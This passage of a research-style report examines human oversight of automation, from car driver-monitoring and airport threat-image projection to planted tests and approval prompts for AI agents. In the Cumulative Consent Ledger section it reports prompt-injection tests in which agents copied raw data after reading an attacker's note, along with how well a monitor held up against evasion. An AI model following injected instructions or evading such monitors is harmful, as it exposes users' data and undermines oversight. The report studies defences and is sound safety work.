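| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
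| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for only one second in total, yet the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. BlueCruise restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 without getting a warning. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

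BlueCruise was one of the four systems that met all of IIHS's requirements for attention reminders. Those requirements cover drivers who stay disengaged, so a system could meet them and still fail to detect one who keeps glancing back at the road.

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that Ford's camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of the road, so she could have used the phone without getting a distraction warning.

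The NTSB recommended that Ford's software add up short glances away from the road and distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone, but it can't require Ford to make these changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB held its hearing in March 2026, according to CBT News. In December 2026, Ford announced that the next version of its hands-free system would drive from highway on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision, according to Levin, in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*.

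### Watching the road without being ready to act

Even a perfect camera would show only where the driver is looking. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 of the 76 people (28%) crashed into it while looking straight at it. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

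In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of code review, people's gaze also did not reliably predict which defects they fixed. In both cases, people could look at a problem without realising they had to act on it.

### Has monitoring prevented crashes?

The IIHS studies show that drivers respond quickly to reminders, but not that they watch the road more overall. The studies were also far too small to measure an effect on crashes. The US has roughly one police-reported crash for every half a million miles driven, and the Autopilot data cover only 12,000 miles.

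Partial automation as a whole doesn't seem to have made driving safer. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, says the institute's data show no benefit from technologies such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring. These systems might have caused more crashes without monitoring, so this finding doesn't show that monitoring is useless.

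Official crash reports also don't show which carmaker's monitoring works best, because a carmaker with a low count may not have heard about many of its crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the US total, but it learned of most of those incidents from data its cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum.

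### Tesla's recall

Tesla changed its monitoring on about two million cars at once, which might have provided better evidence. After a long investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. In December 2023, Tesla issued a recall and carried it out through a software update. The update added checks on drivers and, according to Teslarati, suspended repeatedly inattentive drivers from using Autopilot's steering feature. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by the end of 2025.

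In April 2024, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced a review of whether the update worked, after crashes in updated cars and preliminary tests had raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

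NHTSA also counted at least 20 crashes in updated cars. This doesn't show that the update failed, because we can't tell from the count how many crashes would have happened without it. The camera test is better evidence of a weakness, though it covers only one way of defeating the system. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### How Tesla loosened its reminders

Tesla has also relaxed its checks on FSD drivers. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that Elon Musk had agreed to drop the steering-wheel reminders for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD. Tesla seems to assume that experienced drivers need less supervision. The IIHS studies suggest the opposite, since several groups of drivers became less attentive as they gained experience.

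In 2024, Tesla stopped requiring drivers using Full Self-Driving (FSD) to touch the wheel regularly, as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road. This could be an improvement if the camera works well, because attentive drivers don't need reminders to touch the wheel. In December 2025, Musk wrote on X that FSD would also let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, although most US states ban texting while driving.

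By 2026, some Tesla owners were openly defeating the camera. They used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Owners had also posted videos of themselves sleeping, gaming and watching TV while FSD drove (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*).

NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos can't show how common the behaviour is, since people post videos for attention and most drivers never film themselves. One owner told NBC that the taboo against sleeping had faded as Full Self-Driving got better, as we would expect if drivers were becoming complacent.

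In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government whether Tesla's safeguards still worked when drivers obstructed the camera or wore sunglasses. He also objected to a message that encouraged drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detected that they were drowsy. Drowsy drivers are poorly placed to supervise automation, so suggesting that they use it may undermine the purpose of monitoring.

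### What Europe requires

Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a distraction warning, even if they have no partial automation. The system must warn a driver who keeps looking down for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Drivers can switch it off, but it turns back on when they next start the car.

This rule allows less time than BlueCruise's five seconds at highway speeds, but it applies only to single long looks. It would not have triggered a warning in the recorded seconds before the San Antonio crash, because the driver never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds at a time. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, also rewards systems that warn drivers when their glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. If the San Antonio driver had kept up his pattern, he would have reached that total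 in about 12.5 seconds.

In April 2026, the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's FSD under UN Regulation 171, which covers partial automation in Europe. The approval followed 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. Popa reports that five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without testing the system themselves, and that the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request. Outside researchers therefore can't check how well the driver monitoring performed.

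### Watch mode in AI agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025 with a similar safeguard called "watch mode". On certain sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, users had to supervise the agent. Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and continued when they returned.

OpenAI continued to require user supervision in Operator's successors. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, required active supervision for some critical tasks, such as sending emails. In October 2025, OpenAI released the browser Atlas, whose agent paused on some financial sites to make sure the user was watching. It is unclear whether OpenAI's newer agents still do this. Coding agents have been moving toward less supervision, with features such as Claude Code's auto mode that let them continue without the user.

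Watch mode checks whether users are present, which is a much weaker test than checking whether they are paying attention. The software may be unable to distinguish someone who keeps the page open while reading their phone from someone following every click. This makes watch mode more like a steering-wheel sensor than a camera. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published evidence that watch mode helps users catch more harmful actions.

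Unlike a car, an agent can usually pause safely. A car that stops on a highway may cause a crash, so carmakers have to start with warnings and brake only as a last resort. An agent about to make a payment can stop as soon as the user leaves and wait until they come back. The exceptions are urgent tasks, such as cancelling a leaked password.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

A driver supervises one car, and a hazard may appear at any moment. Many agents work for hours, often several at a time, so that the user can do something else, and requiring constant attention would prevent that.

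Even occasional supervision takes a lot of time when a user runs many agents. If each agent spent 5% of its time on sites where the user has to watch, four agents would take up a fifth of the user's time. Twenty would take up all of it, even if no two ever needed supervision at once. With that many agents, the user would also have to keep switching between tasks and might struggle to remember what each agent was supposed to be doing.

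A user who is watching may still miss the problem, since much of what an agent does is hidden from them. An agent can also do damage on a site or in a folder that nobody thought to label as sensitive.

Watch mode therefore makes most sense for brief steps with visible consequences, such as checking the recipient and amount of a payment. The agent could do the preparation unattended, then save up several such steps for the user to supervise in one sitting. People then wouldn't have to stay alert for longer than they can manage.

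Software could look for better signs of engagement than an open page, such as whether the user opened the file they are approving. But users could learn to open and close the file without reading it, just as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Planted test cases check more directly whether a reviewer notices problems.

### What monitoring costs

Cameras that monitor attention also record people in private moments. After the San Antonio crash, investigators recovered a photograph the car took of its driver two seconds before impact, in which one eye appeared to be closed. Ford asks drivers to agree to share data with the company when they first activate BlueCruise, but they can opt out later without losing the feature.

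These records can help investigators. Without the Ford's gaze data, the NTSB would have had much less evidence that brief glances could defeat the timer. EU law puts more weight on privacy. It requires data from distraction warnings to stay within the system, be inaccessible to third parties, and be deleted immediately after processing. These rules could make it harder to learn why a warning failed.

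Using a webcam to monitor an agent's user would be harder to justify. The camera could film other people in a home or office, and an employer might use the data to judge staff. Gaze is a poor guide to how well people review, so the benefit would probably be small. Checking whether a page is open and whether the user has been active reveals much less about them, and the software can do it on the user's own computer without storing anything.

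Monitoring can also be annoying. About half of the warnings in the Tesla study appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Needless reminders like these give drivers a reason to look for ways around the system, and may pressure carmakers to remove reminders that some people need.

The main cost of watch mode is the user's time. Suppose a user has to watch an agent for six minutes and their time is worth $60 an hour, so watching costs $6. If there is a 0.1% chance of a harmful action and the user would catch half of such actions, watching is worthwhile only if the unrecoverable loss would be more than $12,000. If the agent instead asked the user to check the final step for 30 seconds, the check would cost $0.50 and, with the same catch rate, would be worthwhile for any loss above $1,000.

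## Do planted test cases keep reviewers alert?

Airports, hospitals and corporate security teams have tested people with planted cases. With enough planted cases, these organizations can estimate how often people catch a problem, but it is less clear that the tests keep anyone alert. In laboratory experiments, people found more of the rare targets after a short period of frequent targets with feedback. They also raised more false alarms, and the effect faded within a few dozen items.

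### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Because airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software shows whether they found the fake. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and gives the airport a score for each of them. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

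*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake weapons. They would probably catch a smaller share of real weapons, because some of the fakes are too easy. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with bags. Screeners may therefore learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a weapon.

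TIP scores still seem to reflect screeners' detection skill. Screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well in certification tests. At one European airport, TIP scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them.

There doesn't seem to be a published field trial that settles whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real weapons, though Maguire and Dunn drew up a plan to test this on checked baggage for the US Federal Aviation Administration. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent complete TIP results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training.

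### Why people miss rare targets

The case for threat image projection (TIP) rests largely on the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

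The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists agreed to let researchers slip 100 old mammograms into their normal workload over nine months. Half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where they knew they were in a study, and missed only 12% of the cancers. The setting differed as well as the frequency of cancer, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, although people would normally try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real.

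People might miss more rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items (lower sensitivity), or because they want more evidence before they report one (a stricter threshold). Researchers separate the two with this formula:

**sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

*z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the clinic, the radiologists caught 70% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37. In the laboratory, they caught 88% and wrongly flagged 27%, which gives 1.79. By this measure, they were better at recognising cancer in the laboratory and more willing to report it, although the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

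Most research finds that only the threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts in threshold, so the true shift may be smaller than the average.

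If planted tests only lower reviewers' threshold for refusing an action, reviewers will catch more dangerous actions but also refuse more safe ones. Suppose one in 2,000 of an agent's actions was dangerous, and its reviewers improved as much as the radiologists did between the clinic and the laboratory. By a rough estimate, they would refuse about 780 more safe actions for each additional dangerous one they caught, so a higher catch rate alone does not make planted tests worthwhile.

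### Do bursts of frequent targets help?

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. People searched 1,000 simulated baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interspersed ten bursts of 40 images in which half had a target and people received feedback. With these bursts, people missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from images without them stayed about the same.

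Later experiments with professionals were more encouraging. Bursts loosened the threshold and also improved sensitivity for baggage screeners and for specialists who look for cervical cancer. But the effect wears off over a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe tried to make the benefit last by planting fake targets throughout the task. They told participants about the fakes and gave feedback only on those. Participants looked for a letter T in a noisy image in the first experiment and a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour in the second. Both experiments compared this method with having two people read every image, which takes about as much work. Planting targets led participants to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The study was small, with only 13 people searching under both methods, but Chen and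 Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Planted cases may also need to resemble the problems reviewers are meant to catch. In another of Wolfe's experiments, people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game, where players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see planted file deletions every week may therefore be no better at noticing an agent's attempt to leak a password.

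Feedback after every item can make things worse. Caruso and colleagues found that it was associated with a larger shift in the threshold, probably because it keeps reminding people that there was nothing to find. Agent software should therefore give feedback on planted cases without confirming that each ordinary action was safe. Some researchers have made people more careful by falsely telling them they had missed targets, but this is as misleading as inventing a danger.

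### What simulated phishing teaches

Simulated phishing is probably the most common use of planted tests at work. Employers send staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link usually sees a short lesson. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested these lessons in a randomised experiment with about 19,500 employees of a US health system, who received ten fake phishing emails over eight months. Employees assigned to training fell for the emails only about two percentage points less often than those given no training. Most people spent very little time on the lessons.

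This result is discouraging for tests meant to teach. An employee who clicks a bad link is usually trying to do something else, and can close the lesson to get back to it. Someone who has just failed a planted test while using an agent is in much the same position. But ten emails in eight months would do little to make phishing seem common, so the study is weaker evidence about the frequent tests that airports use.

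Even if tests teach nothing, they can still measure how people behave, but the results depend heavily on the bait. In the same study, about 31% of recipients clicked on the most successful email and fewer than 2% on the least successful. An employer that switched from the most successful email to the least successful would see the click rate fall sharply even if no one had become more careful. Developers who want to track a catch rate over time should keep the planted cases equally difficult.

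### Planted errors for agents' reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses one, their employer could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. One advantage is that reviewers don't have to notice that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train agents on users' approvals, which would reward agents for whatever tired reviewers let through. Planted errors could show how far to trust those approvals.

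This measure may become more necessary as people supervise more agents at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists saturated human oversight among its failures of concern. A falling catch rate on planted errors would be one sign of saturation.

No developer appears to have published results from planting errors in the work of people who use agents for their own jobs. Anthropic's experiment with swapped prompts came close, but it used paid testers and planted only one command per tester.

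How often to plant errors depends on their purpose. Wolfe's bursts added 400 images to 1,000 real ones. At that rate, someone who answers 100 approval prompts a day would get 40 test prompts as well. At 50 cents of the user's time per prompt, as in the earlier examples, the tests would cost $20 a day. Planting one case per 200 prompts would cost 25 cents a day, but if the effect fades after a few dozen prompts, the reviewer would answer most prompts after it had worn off. A burst just before someone reviews a batch of consequential actions might be a better use of the time, though nobody has tested this with agents.

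### How many planted cases are enough?

Measuring reviewers' catch rates takes fewer planted cases per day than keeping them alert, but a precise estimate for one person takes a long time. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted cases, their observed catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 86%. They may be missing anywhere from one in seven dangerous actions to about half. At one planted case per 200 prompts and 100 prompts a day, collecting those 20 results takes 40 working days.

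| Planted cases | Caught | 95% interval | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 86% | 40 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | 200 |

Detecting a decline is harder still. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a reviewer's catch rate had fallen from 70% to 50%, an employer would need about 93 planted cases before the fall and 93 after it. Each set would take about 186 working days, and the agent and the reviewer's job could both have changed by the end.

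Employers can also learn little from a single miss. A reviewer who steadily catches 70% of planted cases would miss one about every seven working days, so an employer who ordered a break after each miss would often be responding to chance.

Pooling reviewers' results works much better. Fifty reviewers would produce 1,000 results in 40 working days, enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about three percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends using aggregated data for airport screeners, with a large library of representative threats. Developers could use pooled results to compare two approval prompt designs or check whether catch rates fall late in the day.

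### Making a test harmless

A planted test must do no damage if the reviewer approves it. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and record numbers and kept the results out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality, the researchers revealed that the case was a test. An agent's software could run a test like this:

1. It pauses the agent before a real action and stores that action.
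2. It shows the user a prepared dangerous request. The "approve" button records an answer but has no connection to any tool.
3. It tells the user straight away that this was a test, whether they approved or refused.
4. It shows the real request and waits for a new decision.

The software also has to discard any other effects of the user's answer. If the user clicks "always allow" on a planted command, the resulting rule could let a real one through later. The agent should not see the answer, because it might treat a refusal as an instruction about its actual task. Since some users copy commands and run them by hand, a planted command should point to a file or address that doesn't exist.

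Planting errors in finished work requires more care, because a reviewer may pass the work on. The safest method is to plant the error in a separate copy that no one can publish or merge.

### What planted tests cost

Reviewers can learn to recognise planted cases. A planted command is easy to spot if it names an unfamiliar folder or has nothing to do with the current task. Developers could make planted cases more realistic by adapting mistakes that agents have made, and could check the result by asking reviewers to guess which requests were fake. If reviewers can tell, their catch rate on planted cases will overstate how well they catch real mistakes.

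Users may also mistake a real danger for a test. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous and one prompt in 200 is planted, about 10 of every 11 dangerous-looking requests will be fake. Someone in a hurry might assume a real one is fake and approve it, because failing a test has no consequences. Others might refuse it but not investigate why the agent tried to leak a password. Telling users right after they respond to a test helps with the second problem, because they can treat any dangerous request without that message as real.

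Secret tests could damage trust, especially if users find out by accident. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the fakes because they thought they couldn't deceive professional radiologists. Developers can likewise tell users that tests will happen without telling them when, and let people who use an agent at home turn the tests off.

At work, planted tests are also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to game it. Employers would also need to count refusals of safe actions, or reviewers could score well by refusing everything. Individual scores could also be unfair. Among 100 reviewers who all had a true catch rate of 70%, about five would catch half or fewer of their 20 planted cases by chance. Reporting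 only group averages would avoid punishing unlucky reviewers and would still show whether the approval prompts were working.

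## What keeps users thinking at consequential steps?

Users may think harder about an agent's work if they have to do part of it themselves. For example, they could take over a task for a few minutes, write down what they expect before seeing the agent's answer, or help plan the job. In flight-simulator experiments from the 1990s, people noticed more failures after briefly taking over an automated task. There is less evidence on agents, where the clearest improvement has come from showing users more about what they are approving. Most of these measures take time, and in one experiment people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

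### Automation that varies and automation that hands work back

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

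After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. The constant group included people whose system was consistently poor, so predictability may make people check less even when the automation isn't very good.

Making an agent inconsistent on purpose would be a bad way to keep users alert. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 1% of them fail, and its user catches 30% of the failures, so seven get through. If the developer makes the agent alternate between failure rates of 1% and 5%, about 30 actions will fail, and even if the user now catches 70% of those failures, about nine will get through. But agents already do better at some tasks than others, so the software could warn users when an agent starts a task it often gets wrong.

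In the same experiment, when people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation varied. Someone who stops other work for two minutes to check a payment may therefore do much better than someone who glances at it during a meeting, provided the problem is visible on the screen.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether temporarily handing an automated task back to people would help them monitor it. People monitored an automated engine display over three 30-minute sessions while also steering and managing fuel. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been catching too few failures took over. The control groups never took over.

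All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation resumed, both groups that had used manual control caught significantly more. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose their picture of a process when they stop running it.

A clerk whose agent prepares 45 refunds a day could prepare five of them by hand, since the manual period took up a ninth of the experiment. If a refund takes five minutes to prepare and 30 seconds to check, this would add about 22 minutes a day. That might be worthwhile for large payments, but probably not for filing receipts. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show whether one session a day would be enough.

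Handing work back only to people whose checking has slipped would interrupt fewer users. The researchers could identify these people within 40 minutes in the simulator. Agents' harmful actions are much rarer, so identifying users who have stopped checking carefully could take weeks, even with planted errors.

### Training that includes failures

People might also check more if they have already seen the automation fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

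Experiencing the failures worked better than hearing about them, but only for the kind of failure people had experienced. People who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and made fewer omission errors (overlooking a problem because the automation didn't report it). They didn't become less complacent about the aid's diagnoses or make fewer commission errors (acting on wrong advice).

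A related experiment by the same group, also with 24 people, measured how much information participants looked at before accepting the aid's advice. Those who had experienced rare failures in training checked more thoroughly, though the training may not have eliminated complacency. People who followed false advice tended to have checked less.

In the experiments, training reduced complacency but was not shown to eliminate it. These results therefore need not conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

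Agent developers could offer a short practice session on a disposable project. It would need to include both kinds of failure. In one exercise, the automated check might miss a harmful command, and in another, the agent might give a convincing but wrong reason for deleting a folder. The session would delay useful work, so it makes more sense for staff who review payments every day than for someone trying an agent at home.

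### Making users commit, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision step so that people have to think before they can accept a system's answer. They may have to record their own answer first, wait for the system's answer to appear, or ask to see it. One aim is to prevent anchoring, in which people who see an AI system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

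*To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions from an AI system. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

People who enjoy effortful thinking less may need the most help but gain the least, which a developer could miss by looking only at the average result. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research as evidence that these people are more likely to overrely on AI.

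Ibrahim and colleagues cite more recent work on agents by Feng and colleagues (2024) and by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in which adding friction or delegating only selected steps changed how much people relied on AI in multi-step tasks. Such a change is an improvement only if people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones.

Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice. Before showing the amount, its software has the user enter what the payment should be, and the user types $490. If the agent has prepared a payment of $4,900, the software can compare the two figures, show both and hold the payment, so the user doesn't have to spot the extra zero.

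Cognitive forcing works only if the user could give a reasonable answer without the AI, but people often use agents because they don't know the answer or don't want to work it out. A user who has asked an agent to repair a database may not know which command it should run, but could still say which database it should change and whether it should delete anything.

Cognitive forcing also addresses only part of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as either accepting a wrong output or delegating something that a person should not have delegated. Asking users what payment they expect addresses the first but not the second, such as when a user feels so well protected that they give the agent access to a second bank account. To address offsetting, the question would have to come when the user connects the account.

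The main drawbacks are time and annoyance. If the question about invoices takes 15 seconds to answer, a user who pays 40 invoices a day spends ten minutes on it. Low ratings matter too, because users who dislike a safeguard may switch it off or choose another product. As with any other prompt, developers should ask such questions only when the likely saving justifies the interruption.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

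The Cumulative Consent Ledger instead has the software gather the evidence and leaves the user to judge it. It was the most detailed of the four prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. People approved less than half as many harmful requests with it as with the short, conventional prompt, but took twice as long.

The Ledger follows four design principles:

- Quote the restriction the user set at the start, word for word.
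- Show the exact action that will run, taken from the software's own record and not from the agent's description, and check again if the action changes after the user has reviewed it.
- State the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps.
- Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show where evidence is missing.

It's unclear how much the Ledger's way of organising this information helps compared with the third prompt, which gives the same facts in a plain log. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as the type of task. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They would need at least 76 people per prompt instead of 20 to detect a difference of about this size reliably, and probably more because decisions by the same person tend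 to be similar.

The effect on legitimate requests is just as uncertain. Compared with the log, the Ledger could have lowered their approval rate by almost 11 percentage points or raised it by more than seven.

Participants' confidence matched their accuracy better with the Ledger than with the other prompts. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is 0 for someone who is always certain and right, and 0.25 for someone who always gives 50%. The average was 0.210 with the conventional prompt, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the Ledger. This is encouraging because the checklist interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. But both evidence-rich prompts were hard work. On a standard workload questionnaire, the Ledger scored 43.0 and the conventional prompt 27.3.

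The Ledger can help users only if its statements are true. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues gave the Ledger's monitoring software 120 situations in which an agent's next action would break the user's restriction. The software flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to decide in the other six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless situations.

With the user's original restriction to compare against, the full software flagged 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without it, the software flagged only 30, and false alarms rose from five to 15. Writing a restriction such as "summary totals only" at the start of a task may be one of the most useful contributions a user can make, because it takes a few seconds and gives the software a rule to enforce throughout.

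The software did worse in tougher tests, flagging 60 of the 80 violations when the researchers simulated an attacker trying to evade it and 51 when parts of its record were missing. A user who sees a confident but wrong statement might be worse off than one who has to read the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing this by showing people deliberately wrong summaries.

They also let the software block actions without human review. The number of runs with a harmful effect fell from 52 to six out of 120 with one small AI model as the agent, and from 58 to seven out of 120 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the violations it can recognise and refer a case to the user when the evidence is incomplete.

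### Does approving a plan replace checking the work?

Some agents present a plan before they start, or let the user help write it. This lets users correct a misunderstanding before it causes damage, and they seem to do so, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans.

But users may check the later steps less carefully because they have approved the plan. The experienced developers cited by Mitchell and colleagues, who trusted an agent to do what its plan said, may be an example. It's unclear how common this is, or whether the developers would have checked more without a plan. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same task, showing only one group a plan to approve, and making the agent do something harmful halfway through. If the group with the plan caught fewer of these actions, approving it probably made them complacent.

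Users have good reason to keep checking after they approve a sensible plan, because an agent can depart from it. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a plan to reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals would have been fine, but the agent read a supplier's note containing an attacker's instructions and copied the raw rows into the file. In tests without blocking, their two agents proposed harmful actions in 58 and 64 of 120 runs in which an attacker controlled some of the content. More capable agents might resist better, but a user who approves a plan can't know what the agent will read later.

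Developers could make a plan more useful by having software check each of the agent's actions against it. "Clean up old build files and tell the team" is too vague for software to enforce well, so the plan would need to say something like "delete the 14 files in the builds folder that are over 30 days old, then email the five people on the project list". If the agent then tried to delete a fifteenth file or email a sixth person, it would have to ask the user first.

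Agents have good reasons to change their plans, for instance when a tool fails. If the software asked users to approve every change, they would soon get approval fatigue. It would make more sense to ask only when a change adds a recipient, exposes new data or has an effect the user can't reverse, and to let the agent reorder harmless steps.

In joint planning, who goes first may also matter. If the agent starts by writing a complete plan, the user may just correct its wording and miss what it left out. Asking the user first for their goal and restrictions should reduce this anchoring, though this needs testing with agents. Writing these down might take five minutes, which is reasonable for a job that will run for hours but not for one the user could finish by hand in ten minutes.

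### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

All of these measures assume that users have the skill to judge an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users can lose this skill, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that repeated approvals tire people within a session, and that over a longer period people lose skills they no longer practise.

There is fairly direct evidence for the first, including the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence for the second mostly concerns people who use AI, not people who supervise it. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with AI had reduced brain connectivity, but we can infer little from that about whether approving an agent's commands makes a programmer worse at spotting dangerous ones. A better test would follow two groups of programmers for several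 months, one approving an agent's work and the other doing similar work by hand, and then have both look for errors in unfamiliar code.

Mitchell and colleagues' main practical contribution is an inventory of measures, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents. The last column of the table roughly assesses how far researchers have tested each type of measure with agents.

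| Type of measure | Examples | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view first, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind | Some, mostly of alerts and added friction |
| Decision design | Users review related actions together, and software checks whatever needs no human judgement | The most, including the Ledger, scheduled checks and Anthropic's automated check |
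| Behavioural monitoring | Employers track review times and refusals, or plant errors | A few measurements of catch rates, but little on whether monitoring improves them |
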